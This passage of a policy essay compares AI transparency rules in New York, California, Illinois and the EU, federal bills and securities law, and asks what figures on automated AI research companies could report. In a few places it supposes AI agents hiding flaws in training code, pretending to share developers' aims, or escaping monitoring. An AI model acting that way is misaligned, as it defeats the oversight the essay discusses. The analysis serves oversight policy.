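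| New York | Summary of risk assessments | DIGIT | Every three months, or a schedule DIGIT accepts | Framework; a report on each released model | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois | Summary of risk assessments | State emergency management agency | Regularly | Framework | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU | Model report, including use in building other models | European AI Office | At release, then usually every six months for the most capable models | Summary, if needed to assess or reduce risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

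For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the largest EU fine would be €600 million. A first violation in New York would cost it at most $1 million, or about half an hour's turnover. The state penalties would hardly deter such a company, though it might worry about the publicity.

### How far the rules reach

| Dashboard matter | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| How much research AI does | Only if the company's own risk assessment covers it | A description of the model's use, with no required percentage |
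| How many agents run at once | Not required | Not required |
| How companies review agents' work | The framework must cover models that evade oversight; no rates | A description of security measures; no rates |
| What goes wrong | Serious incidents, reported to the state | Serious incidents, reported to the AI Office |
| How companies divide compute | Not required | Total compute used to train a model, but no division by purpose |

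The rules cover incidents better than other matters, but only serious incidents. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the break-in at Hugging Face. It adds that neither law requires companies to disclose anything specific to automated research, even rough indicators of oversight.

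A company that raises billions from investors but sells nothing would fall below the revenue thresholds, so the quarterly summaries in California and New York wouldn't apply to it, however capable its internal models were. Outsiders would also have no released models to examine.

### One report for three sets of rules

Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wrote their standard so that one report could meet the legal requirements of California, New York and the EU. The report is a safety case on whether a model has the means, motive and opportunity to do serious harm.

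For an agent that maintains training code, the company would ask whether the agent is skilled enough to hide a flaw in the code, whether it shows any tendency to do so in tests, and whether a reviewer or monitor would catch the flaw before the code ran. Delaney and colleagues expect that arguments that a model lacks the means to cause harm will weaken as models improve. They think arguments that it lacks the motive will probably matter most in the long run, but these are hard to support because models sometimes pretend to share their developers' aims.

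Under the standard, companies would answer the same questions about employees who might steal or misuse a model. They would send these answers to regulators in a separate confidential annex, because details of how a company screens and monitors its staff would help a dishonest employee avoid detection.

Much of the suggested evidence would suit a dashboard. On automation, a company could compare the compute used for AI-designed experiments with that used for human-designed ones, and its spending on AI models for research with researchers' salaries. On review, it could report how much AI-written code enters live systems unread, what share of known bad behaviour its monitors flag, and how often they raise false alarms. The threshold for reporting misbehaviour is deliberately low. The suggested evidence does not include a count of agents.

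A company would update its safety case within 14 days if any of the three kinds of risk had increased, or if a significant and unforeseen incident had cast doubt on the case. Quarterly reports would cover small changes that add up. The standard would also go beyond the legal minimum by requiring companies to present the best arguments against their own conclusions. They would have to explain why they had left out any suggested evidence, because readers otherwise can't tell whether a missing test was unnecessary or went badly.

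The standard is less suitable for providing regular figures. Companies would not have to include every item in every report, so a series could have gaps. A system is in scope if it poses a higher risk than anything the company has released, for example because it is more capable or has fewer safeguards. The standard does not list running more copies as an example, so a company might go from 1,000 to 30,000 agents on the same model without clearly having to make a new case.

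Companies would also judge a model's risk by how much it adds to the risk from publicly available AI. This is reasonable for deciding whether one more model makes the world more dangerous. But if a rival released a model with strong hacking abilities, the added risk from a similar internal model would seem smaller, even though agents inside the company could do as much damage as before.

### Proposals for federal law

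According to Fist and colleagues, the US government used the Defense Production Act in January 2024 to collect information of this kind privately from frontier developers. That September it proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent, but never finalised it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has since made the most specific proposal for operational figures. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes requiring developers to file confidential quarterly reports on research automation and to report a material change in automation within four business days of discovering it. ARI borrowed this schedule from the reports that listed US companies file for investors.

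Its duties would apply to companies that have passed the 10²⁶ threshold and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would cover such a company even if it had no revenue, unlike the state laws' main duties.

The filings would centre on figures that an auditor can check, including the share of compute devoted to autonomous work in each of four broad categories and the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined. Companies could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' work the AI had replaced, but only as a supplement. Companies would also report whether supervisors had enough time and information to assess the work and could intervene before anyone used it.

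The compute figure would need a careful definition. Suppose agents use 10% of a company's research compute, and one of them launches a training run that uses another 60%. The autonomous share is 70% if the run counts because an agent started it, but 10% if only the agents' own running time counts. ARI would leave these measurement rules to a regulator and put only the broad categories in the statute, so that the rules could change as research does.

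The public would receive summaries of only the category covering safety, evaluation and oversight, which ARI considers less commercially sensitive and more useful to readers. The government would also publish an annual report of combined industry figures. A company would face penalties for knowingly false statements or for failing to keep records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone.

Fist and colleagues take almost the opposite view of what the law should require. They want companies to publish much more than ARI does, including how often people review each type of task, how compute is divided, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. But they recommend that Congress require disclosure only about risk management, incidents and the documents that describe how models should behave, and that it also protect whistleblowers.

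They argue that commercial worries about the other figures are manageable, because leading companies probably know most of the general technical facts already and the public interest in how far each company has automated its research is extraordinary. That argument weakens their case for leaving publication to companies. If publishing such important figures would do little commercial harm, the main remaining obstacle is that companies may not want to publish them. Two of their tests for new policy may explain their caution: it should impose little burden if the risks prove small, and it should not create a regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse.

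OpenAI has called for the tracking of progress towards recursive self-improvement to be both mandatory, as in ARI's proposal, and public, as in the Institute for Progress's. A law based on OpenAI's call would go further than either proposal, but it would still have to define what counts as progress.

Anthropic's policy framework relies on safety frameworks, system cards and regular risk reports. These can contain operational figures, but METR's criticism of Anthropic's August report shows how much a company can leave out of the public version. Amodei's later proposal for legal speed limits would probably require companies to report figures regularly.

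### Bills in Congress

On 4 December 2026, the AI policy publication Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Congress was considering three major proposals on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act contains the clearest reporting duties. Fist and colleagues summarise the version introduced in July, which would require developers to publish a safety framework, including how they review risks before using a model internally, and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Developers would also send the Commerce Department periodic confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. This requirement closely follows the state laws and would have the same weakness, since a company could write such a summary without giving an operational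 figure. According to Transformer, Representative Lori Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A rule like this can encourage testing, but it would reveal little about how a company uses a model before applying for approval. The regulator could ask for figures on internal use as part of an application, but the public would get them irregularly, if at all.

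The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The evaluators could collect every figure on a dashboard, and a growth limit would give them a reason to do so. But their access alone would not entitle the public to see the results, and most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If companies kept changing at the rates they reported in 2026, they would be working very differently by the time the first figures were collected.

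The AI Incident Reporting Act, a narrower bill introduced in June, might reveal more about automation. It would require a report when an internal model has shown, unprompted, that it can materially speed up or automate AI research, even if no harm has occurred. Fist and colleagues support the bill. But companies would have to decide what "materially" means, and a report would show only that a model had met that threshold. Anthropic's agents may have met it long ago, in which case one early report would not show how the share of AI-led research changed afterwards.

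### Figures for investors

Securities law has already brought some operational figures into public view. In the October filing for its share sale, Anthropic reported that AI writes over 90% of its code. According to Infobae, the company also reported in the filing that daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic has more reason to get such figures right in a filing than in a blog post.

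A buyer of shares can sue if a registration statement, the main document for a public offering, misstates a material fact or misleads by leaving one out. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can also act against false claims. In 2024 it fined two investment firms a combined $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI.

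SEC guidance from 2020 resembles some of the rules a dashboard would need. Under the guidance, a company that reports a performance figure should define it, explain how it calculated the figure, and consider disclosing any material change in the method and its effects. If Anthropic began counting only code that engineers kept for a month, for example, it would have to consider telling investors how the change affected its 90% figure.

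No securities rule specifically requires a company to report its automation share or how many agents escaped monitoring. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that silence alone cannot be the basis for a suit under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, though a half-truth can be. Rules on omissions from registration statements are stricter, but they concern information that matters to investors. A missed case of misbehaviour may matter to the public long before it affects a share price.

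Investors also reward figures that make a company look productive, so a company may report how much code its agents write and describe failures of oversight only as a general risk. Materiality also depends on a company's size. Alphabet and Meta already file quarterly reports, but AI research is only part of each business, so a fact that is material at Anthropic might not be material at either company.

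### Who should see the reports, and who should decide

Confidential reporting allows more detail than public disclosure. Charnock and colleagues also caution that public figures could speed up the race between companies. If one company revealed a large shift of compute towards internal use, competitors might feel pressure to automate faster, even if the figure contained no useful technical information.

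A confidential report protects the public only if officials understand it and are willing to act. If a government received an alarming figure and did nothing, voters might never know. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their standard depends on regulators' capacity to assess what companies submit. Fist and colleagues recommend that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, receive at least $84 million a year and place staff inside companies.

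Secrecy also means that fewer people can notice a false report, whereas anyone can challenge a published figure. SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers employees whose work involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another team who realised that a summary was misleading might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published far more than any law required and tried measures that no legislator would have known to request, but readers could not compare the results. ARI argues that disclosure must be mandatory and uniform because companies have incentives to keep evidence of automation private.

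A mandate could also lead companies to explain less. Lawyers may reduce each report to the minimum, and staff may stop writing candid assessments that a court could later read. Requiring a short set of factual figures and protecting voluntary additions made in good faith would limit this. Agent counts, monitoring coverage, the share of important changes that people review, and an index of research compute are reasonable candidates for the required set, because an evaluator can check them against records. The automation share should probably be added once independent graders can agree on it.

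Requiring every figure now could lock poor definitions into law. The risk is smaller if the statute requires companies to keep records and publish provisional figures, and lets a regulator set and revise the definitions. The EU tried a version of this by putting general duties in the Act and the details in a Code. CSET, the Georgetown policy institute, suggested in 2025 that the Code might become a minimum standard of practice that shapes expectations worldwide. A vague clause could spread in the same way, so it would be worth defining what it means for a model to be "used" before other countries copy the wording.

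The cost of reporting is a weaker objection for the largest companies. Ten full-time staff at $1 million each would cost $10 million a year. That is about 0.025% of Anthropic's yearly spending on compute and infrastructure, if it continues at its recent rate of nearly $10 billion a quarter. For a company with revenue just over $500 million, the same team would cost about 2% of revenue. Smaller developers could reasonably report fewer figures, less often.

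American courts may also limit what governments can make companies publish. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. Courts are generally more willing to allow requirements to disclose plain facts. A law that required companies to publish a count of agents would therefore be easier to defend than one that required them to say publicly whether they thought those agents were dangerous.

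The more immediate obstacle is political. In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. In November 2026, Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the US far behind China. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders, "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

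The government has intervened in companies' decisions despite this opposition. ARI wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. A short public report would interfere less with a company's work than an unexplained block on a release, and it would give officials a basis for their decisions that others could examine. The administration might still reject such a report as regulation, or accept reports that only the government could read.

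An executive order can't repeal a state law. Federal agencies would have to persuade a court to block it, or Congress would have to pass a law that overrides it. Until then, DIGIT's power to add reporting requirements may be the quickest legal way in the United States to get companies to report a few common figures. Its first attempt to use that power would probably face a lawsuit.
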